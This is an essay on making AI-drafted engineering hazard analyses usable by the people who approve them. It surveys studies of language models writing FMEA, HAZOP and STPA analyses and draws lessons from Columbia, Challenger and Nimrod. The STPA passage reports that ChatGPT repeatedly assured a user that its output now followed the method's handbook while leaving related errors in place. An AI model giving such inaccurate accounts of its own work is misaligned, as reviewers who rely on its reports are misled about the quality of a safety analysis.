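# Making AI-Generated Engineering Analyses Understandable to the People Responsible for Them

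## AI-drafted engineering analyses and the people who approve them

An engineering analysis is a technical document that sets out how a design will behave or might fail, so that someone can decide what to do about it. Until recently, engineers wrote all of these documents themselves. Since about 2023, researchers and some engineering teams have been trying out large language models as authors. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) lists report preparation and technical decision support among the everyday jobs that AI can help with. When an AI system drafts most or all of a document meant to inform an engineering decision (an AI-generated analysis), a qualified person (the reviewer) still has to judge it and answer for the decision.

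If the owner of a chemical plant wants 20% more product, the plant needs more feed, which changes the material balances and then the equipment, the drawings and the hazard study. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes a workflow for this kind of job. An engineer states the change, and an agent (a language model that can run software and edit files) updates the project to match, including the hazard study. Programs check the files against each other, the agent repairs what it can, and a person accepts or rejects the result. In a demonstration on an ammonia plant, agents turned a written task into a preliminary design package with simulation files, piping drawings, a layout, equipment datasheets and a hazard study. The design sessions cost USD 224 in model fees.

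At that price, drafting an analysis is nearly free, but reading it is not. Each automatic check tests one rule, for instance that every instrument on a drawing also appears in the instrument list, and prints the file and line where the rule fails. When Schweidtmann planted faults in the project, the checks caught only those their rules covered. They can't catch a hazard that nobody thought of, because it breaks no such rule. The platform therefore distinguishes "checked" revisions from "approved" ones, and only a responsible engineer can approve. No independent engineer has reviewed the ammonia design. One who did would have to decide whether to sign a hazard study that is tidy and agrees with the drawings but may still miss a hazard.

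### The documents and their names

Hazard analysis means identifying, assessing and controlling the conditions that could lead to a loss. There are several methods, which differ mostly in where the analyst starts.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each component or process step can fail and what each failure would cause. The team then usually scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, such as "no cooling water", and works down to basic causes through AND and OR gates. For example, the water stops if both pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant drawing section by section, asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature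 departed from its intended value, and records causes, consequences and safeguards. Much of the research on language models for hazard analysis uses a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the analyst asks whether giving a control command, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon could be dangerous. A command that could be dangerous in one of these ways is called an "unsafe control action".

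A finding is a single item that any of these analyses reports, such as a hazard or a fault. Findings inform requirements, which are statements of what a system must do or what condition it must meet. Verification is checking that the design or the finished system meets those requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

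"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve or correct an AI system's output before it takes effect. The term applies whether that person reviews the output carefully or approves it without scrutiny.

### What language models draft, and how well

The published studies use different methods and cover different industries and model generations, and their headline percentages rarely measure what a reviewer most wants to know.

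Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave general-purpose models the architecture diagrams of several automotive systems and had them produce complete FMEA sheets. Compared with a reference that experienced safety engineers had validated, the models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorizing components, and 70–90% accurate at assigning the three risk scores. The 92% figure measures how accurately the models read the diagrams. That accuracy matters because an FMEA that omits a component omits all of its failures, but it does not show whether the sheet lists the right failures. Poor diagrams markedly lowered the precision of the output, and the models could not reliably invent new ways of detecting a fault.

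A hospital study from the same month, *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models could find failures that experts had overlooked. It examined a web-based system that plans radiotherapy automatically and had already been through two expert FMEAs. Staff used four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to generate 190 candidate failure modes. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that the earlier analyses did not contain.

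The models were much worse at ranking the failure modes than at listing them. Their average risk priority number for those 79 was 110, and the experts' was 36. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the team kept the higher AI score whenever duplicates disagreed. Still, the models gave an average severity of 7.3 where the experts gave 4.1, and a clinic that relied on the AI scores would direct its effort to the wrong places. Only three of the new failure modes passed the high-risk threshold from an earlier study. Of these, the experts gave by far the highest score, 360, to a user skipping the quality check on the assumption that the software or a colleague has already done it.

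The largest test so far comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial projects, all about one malfunction, unintended drive force, in different traffic situations. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate how often a situation arises (exposure), how badly it could hurt people (severity) and how well those involved could avoid the harm (controllability). A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which determines how strict the later safety requirements are. A rating of "QM", for quality management, falls below the lowest ASIL and means that ordinary good practice is enough.

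Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first wrote the hazard description and then rated the risk, with three worked examples each. GPT-5.5 did best on the ASIL, with a macro-F1 of 0.261, a measure on which 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. It chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues sum up the results as plausible hazard narratives with weak risk classification. The scores support the claim of weak classification, but the narratives seem plausible more in their prose than in their reasoning. With worked examples alone, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 on naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 on whether the hazardous event followed the right causal chain for the scenario. Another language model did this scoring, though its marks closely tracked those of certified engineers on a sample.

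Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering made several of them more accurate at assigning the ASIL. But across all nine, the share of hazards that deserved a safety level and got "QM" instead rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For class C hazards, the most serious in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. The prompt that gave readers more reasoning to look at therefore also produced more of the errors that matter most. These results cover one malfunction and a set of general models without special tools. A company's own system might well do better, but it would have to do much better before anyone could skip checking its ratings.

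Recent evidence is scarcest for fault trees. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests how well models use fault trees to track down malfunctions, not how well they draft them. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the most common errors were in planning, such as asking again about a part of the tree that the user had already covered. The evidence on drafting is older. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, McDermid and Habli (2024) found that GPT-4 could trace how a shared cause, such as a loss of power or hydraulics, spreads through a system, but was weak at the logic of failures, which the gates of a fault tree express. Their attempts to correct this weakness through instructions did not work.

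### The older figures

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a paper on how reading an AI's draft can narrow a reviewer's own search, collects results from earlier studies. Three of those results need to be read with their dates and qualifications in mind.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, 78 hazard analysis questions about a simple water heater. They found that 64% of the responses contained something both correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. As they added valves and a heat exchanger to the heater, the incorrect share of the text grew from about a tenth to more than a third.

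In one of their examples, ChatGPT was asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outflowing water above 90 °C. It correctly answered no, but its explanation wrongly stated that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the outflowing water. In fact, cold water coming in cools the tank. A reviewer who checks only conclusions would pass this response, and an engineer who later reused the explanation for another question about the same valve could make a serious mistake.

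The next figure, that only 0.19 to 0.37 of AI-written HAZOP scenarios were valid, comes from a 2026 paper that tested models from 2024. (Siddique's bibliography lists the wrong first author for it.) In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same plant drawing and compared the worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% on text similarity, but almost two in three scenarios failed on validity even at the top of the range. The safeguards leaned heavily toward procedures. Similarity to an expert's worksheet is therefore almost worthless as a sign of quality, and it is roughly what a hurried reader notices.

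Siddique, citing a 2024 paper by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas, reports that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction. This is consistent with other work on STPA. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity-demand system and judged that it may be inadequate without human intervention because of reliability problems. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when the models worked alone.

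*Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024), a set of slides by an STPA specialist at MIT, describes an attempt to have ChatGPT identify the hazards of a generic satellite. Thomas uploaded the method's handbook and, after two hours, 22 prompts and 6,400 words, had two acceptable sentences. A person new to the method typically needs one to three rounds of expert feedback. ChatGPT changed only the words he objected to and left related mistakes in place, and each attempt came with an assurance that it now followed the handbook. Thomas used plain prompts on purpose, because people were proposing to use the tool that way, so his result does not show the best ChatGPT could do, even in 2024. His more lasting concern is that most of the wrong hazards would probably have looked reasonable to someone without training in STPA.

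These studies can't be read as a trend because they use different systems and measures, and the models from 2023 and 2024 are long out of date. However, the writing is repeatedly better than the judgments in it, from the water heater study to *SAFARI*.

### From accuracy to judgment

Better models will raise all of these numbers, but higher numbers may not solve the reviewer's problem. These studies measure accuracy as agreement with an expert reference, and Siddique argues that safety analysis often has no single right answer. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is minor in a supervised assembly cell but critical in the home of a person with dementia.

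Reviewers approve individual analyses, and a tool's average accuracy doesn't show them which rows are wrong. If a tool gets 92% of rows right on average, a sheet of 200 rows probably contains about 16 errors. If the wrong rows look like the right ones, the reviewer can either redo the whole analysis, which cancels the saving from using the tool, or approve it on trust.

Some developers have begun to work on the document itself. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes the output of simple one-line prompts as often inconsistently structured and hard to trace, and raises reviewability as a separate question. In the tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), ordinary software creates a slot for every type of unsafe control action and every resulting safety constraint, and the language model only fills in the slots. The model therefore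 cannot silently skip a type, and a reader can trace each constraint back to the loss it is meant to prevent.

That helps whoever has to read the result, but a filled slot can still contain a wrong entry. The ammonia plant's files were orderly and traceable too, and the engineer who opens its hazard study still has to decide whether to sign. What must such a document be like for a person to be able to judge it?

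## How a correct analysis can be useless to the person deciding

Even if every line of the ammonia plant's hazard study were true, the engineer might still be unable to decide. A statement such as "this relief valve is too small for the new flow" is true or false no matter who reads it, but the usefulness of an analysis also depends on the reader, the time the reader has and the choice the reader faces. An analysis is useful if a qualified person who works through it in the time available can then choose better than they could have without it. A process engineer with a free week might find a document useful that is useless to a plant manager who has to decide this afternoon.

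Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that the accuracy of an AI system's output doesn't determine the quality of the resulting decision, because a person usually decides how to act on that output. The paper responds to some philosophers of AI who think it is acceptable to use a system people can't explain, even for high-risk decisions, as long as it is reliable enough. Their argument is most persuasive in medicine, where some patients will go undiagnosed if doctors choose a less accurate system because they can follow its reasoning.

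In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants without AI help were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by a system that was right 86% of the time were right only 53.9% of the time, mainly because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another experiment, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. Neither experiment involved engineers or long technical documents, so we can infer little from them about the size of these effects in hazard studies. But they show that more accurate output can fail to improve a decision, or make it worse.

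### Four ways to fail

A correct analysis can contain more findings than the reviewer has time to judge, and this failure is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an AI system reports 120 true findings about a design, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to understand and judge each one. Reviewing them all would take 30 hours, so a reviewer with 8 hours would get through only 32.

If one of the 120 findings should stop the project, and the order of the list doesn't indicate which, the reviewer has a 27% chance of reaching it. If three findings matter and the reviewer needs all of them, the chance falls to about 2%. The reviewer could skim all 120 at four minutes each, but no finding would get the attention it needs. If the system adds another 120 true but minor findings, the document gets worse, because the chance of reaching the one decisive finding drops to 13%.

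Real lists can be much longer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, counted 5,396 hazards on NASA's Critical Items List. Reading through them once, at 15 minutes each, would take 1,349 hours, or about 34 working weeks. NASA had classified 4,222 of the items as ones whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of those. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The board called the system exceedingly difficult to manage.

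A short analysis can also fail if the finding that should decide the matter is easy to miss. A reviewer who would have acted on it may read past it because its position, wording or heading doesn't show that it is important. Ranking schemes exist largely to prevent this.

The third failure is certainty that nobody has marked. "The vessel wall will reach 410 °C" might report a measurement, a simulation or a guess. A reviewer can build on a measurement, but should ask what a simulation assumed, and might want a test before relying on a guess. If all three look the same on the page, the reviewer can't tell which of them to question. The board's investigators found this in the shuttle program's hazard reports, many of which rested on words like "believed" or on the fact that earlier flights had gone well. (NASA's later modelling standard is an attempt to make engineers report how far a result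 can be relied on.)

Finally, an analysis may offer no courses of action. "Pump B may lose suction when the tank is low" is a sound finding, but the person in charge has to choose between, say, raising the minimum tank level and fitting an automatic trip. They need to know what each would cost, how much of the problem it would remove and how long they can wait. Without that information, a busy person tends to carry on as before, because that is the only option that needs no further work.

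### Columbia: a true line at the bottom of a slide

About 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The mission lasted 16 days, so engineers had some time to work out whether the damage would matter. On 1 February the orbiter broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

On 24 January, the engineers assessing the damage had briefed the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, using slides from Boeing. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A reader would naturally take this to mean that the heat-resistant tiles were probably safer than the calculation suggested. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, pointed out in a critique that the board printed that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not to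 the predicted damage.

The most important fact on the slide was at the bottom, under several levels of bullet points. The estimated volume of the foam was 1,920 cubic inches, and that of the test pieces was 3. The engineers were therefore applying their model to an object 640 times larger than anything used to calibrate it. (The board's later estimate was 400 times.) Tufte suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a calibration test to enough damage to kill everyone on board.

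The Columbia Accident Investigation Board largely agreed. It concluded that squeezing an engineering analysis onto a slide inevitably loses information, and that where a point is placed and how it is worded can misrepresent its importance. A senior manager could easily have read this slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life. The board also complained that NASA officials kept giving its investigators slides when it expected technical reports.

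The Mission Management Team, which had authority over the flight, heard even less of the analysis. An hour after the 40-minute briefing, a manager gave the team a three-minute spoken version without the slides. In the transcript, he says he is "kind of just jumping to the conclusion". He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam, where it hit and at what angle, but not that the model was hundreds of times outside its tested range. Nobody on the team asked a technical question or requested a written paper, and the official minutes left out the debris strike.

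The analysis itself was not good, although people often tell the story as one of a good analysis badly presented. The model, an equation called Crater, predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted that result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles and ignored the denser material at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but they didn't justify much confidence about an object hundreds of times larger, because nobody knew whether the model would still overestimate damage at that size. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

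The analysis of the wing's leading edge, which has carbon panels instead of tiles, was weaker still. Engineers used a similar equation that had been calibrated with ice. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel, and one of their scenarios had the debris hitting at 21 degrees. Since foam is less dense than ice, they judged that the panel would survive. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board records that some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but that the team did no other analysis of the panels. In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the board concluded that NASA's tools were inadequate to evaluate debris damage and that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge. The notorious slide was about tiles, so even a perfect version would not have described the damage to the leading edge.

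Shuttle managers had decided by 22 January, two days before the briefing, not to ask the Air Force for pictures of the wing, so the slide can't have caused that decision. A clearer slide could at most have helped to reverse it, by showing that the calculation settled very little and that somebody needed to look at the wing.

The engineers did want pictures. But a contractor's manager had told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek them only for a "mandatory need", and most team members could not tell the board what that meant. They needed the pictures to prove that the damage was serious, but had to prove that first to justify getting them. They discussed adding a slide to the briefing that made the case for images, then dropped the idea. I think leaving out that slide was a bigger failure than the badly worded one, because it was the only slide that would have given the managers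 something to do. The chair of the management team had already told a meeting on 21 January that there was "not much we can do about it".

*Columbia* only partly supports the claim that a correct analysis can be useless, because the conclusion was wrong and the engineers themselves accepted it. The managers had also largely made up their minds before they heard it. But one correct and decisive statement, about the size of the foam, was presented to a room full of people and had no effect.

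### Challenger: the charge against the charts and the reply

Tufte had made a much stronger accusation about an earlier accident. The evening before the shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53 °F. They feared that in the cold, the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would not seal in time to hold back the hot gas. The forecast for the launch was between 26 °F and 29 °F. NASA asked the engineers to reconsider, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and *Challenger* was lost with its crew.

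In *Visual Explanations*, Tufte blamed the 13 charts the engineers had prepared. Six contained no data on O-ring temperature or damage, and none plotted one against the other. The charts also left out the flights without damage, so a reader couldn't see whether cold made a difference. Tufte drew the graph he thought the engineers should have shown, plotting an index of O-ring damage against temperature. He wrote that with this graph in front of them, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

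If he were right, this would be a clear example of a correct analysis that failed because of its form. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) argue that he was wrong. Roger Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who worked on the O-ring problem before the accident, so he knew the facts first-hand but also had a reputation to defend.

Their strongest reply is that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 but received none of it. The engineers knew the calculated O-ring temperatures for only two of the relevant flights, 53 °F and 75 °F. Tufte's graph also mixes O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ a lot. On the flight with the 53 °F O-rings, the air was 64 °F.

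They also say Tufte measured the wrong thing. He scored damage to the rings, but the engineers were worried about "blow-by", hot gas getting past a ring that has not yet sealed. The warmer flight had left light gray soot over 30 to 40 degrees of one joint's circumference. The colder one had left black soot over 80 degrees of one joint and 110 degrees of another. To an engineer who knew what the color meant, the colder flight had come much closer to disaster, a difference that a single damage score does not show.

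Two flights are still weak evidence of a trend, as the reply admits. Other tests gave conflicting results. When engineers compressed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75 °F and for more than ten minutes at 50 °F. But in rockets fired on horizontal test stands, rings between 47 °F and 50 °F had held. The engineers suspected that cold was dangerous but could not prove it. Their main argument was that the shuttle should not launch so far outside the conditions in which it had already flown.

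The reply to Tufte seems to me stronger on the facts, because his graph needed data that the engineers did not have. Robison and colleagues concede in it that the presentation was flawed. The engineers could have made a table that compared the two flights side by side and explained the soot, but we don't know whether it would have changed the decision.

In the *Challenger* case, the engineers named a course of action and a temperature, so it is a poor example of missing alternatives. The problem was how NASA would treat inconclusive evidence. According to the reply's account, which some participants dispute, NASA in effect asked the engineers to prove that the flight would fail, when normally they had to show that it was safe. The board found the same reversal in the *Columbia* case. An inconclusive analysis supports waiting if engineers must show that a flight is safe, but launching if they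 must prove that it will fail. The person reading the analysis therefore needs to know which rule applies, and better charts will not provide that information.

### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody could use

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, published in 2009.

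In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech looking back on his Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". The faults he listed included bureaucratic length, obscure language, a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft, and a failure to see the wood for the trees. He called the documents decorative "shelf-ware". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* adds that audits tended to examine the process of producing a safety case rather than its contents. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, consultancy fees for the second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million.

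As with *Columbia*, the content was also bad. The extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* calls the safety case "riddled with errors" and says it "missed the key dangers". Better writing can't add a missing hazard, so a clear ten-page version with the same contents would still have been wrong.

In a large document, though, a reader may not notice that the analysis is unfinished. The executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reports that BAE Systems had left hazards "Open" and "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation of further work. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how many there were and gave the impression that the job was complete, which reassured the customer's representatives. A one-page summary with the number of open hazards at the top would have made that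 very hard to do. A nonspecific recommendation like "further work is required" also gives the reader nothing to approve or refuse.

The review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" may be the most important of these. Haddon-Cave had criticized the routine outsourcing of safety cases to industry, and people who write their own analysis have to think about the risks as they write. A team that has an AI system draft the analysis loses that benefit, even if the draft is excellent.

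### Software bugs that AI systems find

Open-source software projects have already had to handle large numbers of AI-written findings, and much of the trouble in 2025 came from false reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent many hours refuting AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist. At the end of January 2026 they stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send junk. Better models should reduce this accuracy problem.

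Accurate bug reports can also cause disputes. In late 2025, the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a set of audio and video tools, objected publicly after Google's AI bug finder reported a genuine flaw in the decoder for an obscure video format from a 1990s game. They did not dispute the flaw, but complained that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code and then leaving the volunteers to fix them against a disclosure deadline. Google also has a reasonable argument, because attackers can search the same code and a flaw is still there if nobody reports it. But more accurate reports would not have given the volunteers more time.

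Mozilla had a better experience in early 2026, when Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for bugs in Firefox. They sent Mozilla reports with minimal test cases, which are small inputs that trigger the fault. An engineer could run the test case and see the failure without following the whole argument. In the earlier example, cutting the time per finding from 15 minutes to 4 would let the reviewer judge all 120 findings in the 8 hours available.

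Reviewers usually can't test a hazard finding by causing the accident it describes, such as a reactor explosion, but they can rerun a calculation or look up the line on a drawing that the finding depends on. These checks are much quicker when the analysis gives the inputs and the place to look.

### Is an unusable analysis just an incomplete one?

A skeptic might say that all of this describes ordinary incompleteness. An analysis that doesn't mark what is certain, or doesn't set out the options, lacks statements it ought to contain, and adding them would fix the problem. On this view, "usefulness" just means completeness, which engineers have always known documents need.

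The skeptic is mostly right about unmarked certainty and missing options. The *Columbia* team dropped a slide about images, and the Nimrod safety case left out recommendations. A good checklist could catch both omissions.

An analysis can also fail because it is too long or buries important facts, even when nothing is missing. The list of 120 findings leaves nothing out, and adding to it makes it harder to use. The decisive fact about the foam was already on the slide. One could call a document "complete" only if this reader can use it for this choice in eight hours. Completeness would then depend on the reader, the time and the choice, and the disagreement would only be about which word to use.

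The distinction also matters to anyone who has to fix an analysis. Suppose a developer treats the 120 findings as incomplete and has the AI system add a certainty label and two alternatives to each. If the additions take the reviewer another 5 minutes per finding, reading them all takes 40 hours instead of 30, and in 8 hours the reviewer gets through 24 findings instead of 32. The additions may well be worth having, but only if the developer also shortens the list, groups related findings or puts the ones that could change the decision first.

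## What comprehensible means, and what it does not

Comprehensibility, like completeness, depends on the reader. An analysis is comprehensible if a stated kind of reader can understand it well enough for a stated purpose in the time available. A claim that an AI system writes "comprehensible" analyses therefore means little unless it specifies the reader, the purpose and the time limit.

Suppose the hazard study for the enlarged ammonia plant gives a relief valve's capacity as 9,000 kg of gas an hour and the new worst case as 10,400. A process engineer with an hour can look up both figures and decide whether to order a larger valve. A plant manager with ten minutes can see that the project needs a larger valve, which is enough to set a budget but not to judge whether 10,400 is right. An investigator who asks five years later why nobody replaced the valve will need to know where the 10,400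 figure came from, which the two numbers alone don't show.

Some people need to understand more than others, but the facts are the same for all of them. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) notes that a reader can be satisfied with a false explanation.

### What it takes to understand something

Chazette and co-authors define explainability formally, and their definition is relational in the same way. A system is explainable in some aspect, for an addressee in a given context, if and only if some explainer can give the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect in that context. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition and applies it to AI tools that turn written requirements into software design diagrams. The addressee is a requirements engineer, the aspect is why the tool produced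 a particular diagram, and the context is the engineer's project and its regulations.

This definition adds the condition that an explanation must succeed. A tool that prints three pages of reasons has not explained the diagram if the engineer still doesn't understand it. The explainer can be someone other than the system, such as a colleague who knows the tool well. However, a system can be explainable in this sense while its reports are incomprehensible, for example if a reviewer needs a week of conversations with the developer to make sense of them. The definition doesn't include a separate time limit, so any limit would have to be part of the context. It also doesn't define understanding.

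*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition of understanding. To a first approximation, she defines it as a commitment to a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information. That information must be "grounded in fact", respond to reasons or evidence, and enable "nontrivial inference", argument and perhaps action.

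An engineer who understands the relief-valve finding can connect the gas flow to the valve's capacity and to the pressure in the vessel. If the manufacturer's datasheet gives a higher capacity, the engineer changes their mind. If the owner would accept 10% more product instead of 20%, the engineer can work out whether the old valve is large enough, even though the study never mentioned that case. A reader who can only repeat that the valve is too small knows the conclusion but doesn't understand much.

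Barrett and colleagues ask only for understanding that is sufficient for the decision, and propose tests of whether the decision-maker has it. Requiring literally "comprehensive" understanding would rule out almost every reviewer, since nobody learns everything about a chemical plant in eight hours. Barrett and colleagues also follow Elgin in allowing "felicitous falsehoods", deliberate simplifications that are true enough to reveal how something works. For example, treating a gas as ideal is usually harmless at low pressure, but can mislead badly at the pressures inside an ammonia reactor.

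### Readable diagrams with parts missing

A text or drawing is readable if its intended readers can take in the words and layout easily. Shah and colleagues interviewed ten requirements engineers from regulated industries such as aerospace, cars and medical devices, and nine complained that they couldn't see why the tools had produced what they did. The diagrams were well structured, but they left out parts of the system, oversimplified its behavior and ignored error handling. One team from the car industry found that a diagram lacked interactions between the braking system and the central controller, and the tool had not flagged the omission. Another participant said that a written requirement clearly told the system to pause, but that the tool had left this out without explanation.

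Those diagrams were easy to read, but the problem was what they left out. Listing the requirements that the tool had not used would make each diagram longer and uglier, but the engineer would know where to look. A piping drawing, by contrast, is unreadable to most people but comprehensible to a process engineer.

Interviews with ten people recruited through LinkedIn can't show how common such omissions are, and newer models may well make fewer of them. But the interviews do show why the engineers kept checking diagrams against the original requirements by hand, which used up much of the time the tools had saved.

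### A clear explanation that is false

ChatGPT's answer about the water heater is a good test of the definition. The answer includes the claim that the inflow valve doesn't affect the temperature of the outflowing water. The claim is short and any engineer can follow it, but someone who believes it will misunderstand how the heater works.

By Elgin's standard, that person doesn't understand the heater, because the belief is not grounded in fact. It's still more useful to call the explanation comprehensible but false than to reserve "comprehensible" for true analyses. Otherwise, nobody could test for comprehensibility without first settling whether the analysis is right, which is the reviewer's job. Because the explanation is clear, an engineer who knows that cold water cools a tank can refute it at once. The engineer couldn't do that with a vaguer sentence, such as "the inflow valve may influence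 thermal behavior under certain conditions".

Clarity can also make people agree with a false claim, so a more persuasive analysis is not necessarily a more comprehensible one. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct findings in an analysis and 60% of the wrong ones. A rewrite that raises those figures to 98% and 85% makes the analysis more persuasive, while one that changes them to 95% and 30% helps the reviewer tell right from wrong. Counting how often reviewers agree can't distinguish the two rewrites, so experiments on persuasion have to include findings that the experimenters know are wrong.

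A whole document can mislead in the same way as a single sentence. Barrett and colleagues use the term "pathological coherence" for a safety case that is coherent because its writers left out the awkward facts. They suggest asking whether the case is coherent only because it narrows the boundary of the system. For instance, a study of the relief valve might be faultless because it covers only the valve and not the undersized pipe behind it.

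### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A claim is verifiable if a person or a program can establish whether it is correct. The clearest examples are in mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that results without a formal check may contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew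 three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that the result on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. People had edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

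Others couldn't get through the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those solved and tried to read the proof. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee doesn't mention whether Lean had checked the proof, but a check would not have made it easier to read. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had been formally checked.

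Even after Lean accepts a proof, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. If a definition in the formalization is slightly wrong, Lean has checked a proof of something else. Lee points out that AI-generated formalizations have had problems before.

If the translation is right, whether the check is enough depends on what the reader wants to do. A mathematician can use the theorem as a step in another proof without following the argument, but has to know why the method works to apply it to a neighboring problem. Peter Woit, in a hostile post called *Slopocalypse*, writes that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, but that this is only a proxy for new understanding, which is what matters. A mathematician who solves a problem with a machine-checked proof that nobody follows earns the credit without adding to that understanding.

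Engineers are often in the position of the first mathematician. If a program proves that two valves in the ammonia plant can never be open at the same time, a reviewer who needs only that fact can accept it after confirming that the formal statement describes the right valves. But if the maintenance crew wants to disconnect one of the sensors for a day, the reviewer has to know whether the proof relied on that sensor, and they can't learn that from a result of "verified" alone.

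### Understanding the plant without understanding the model

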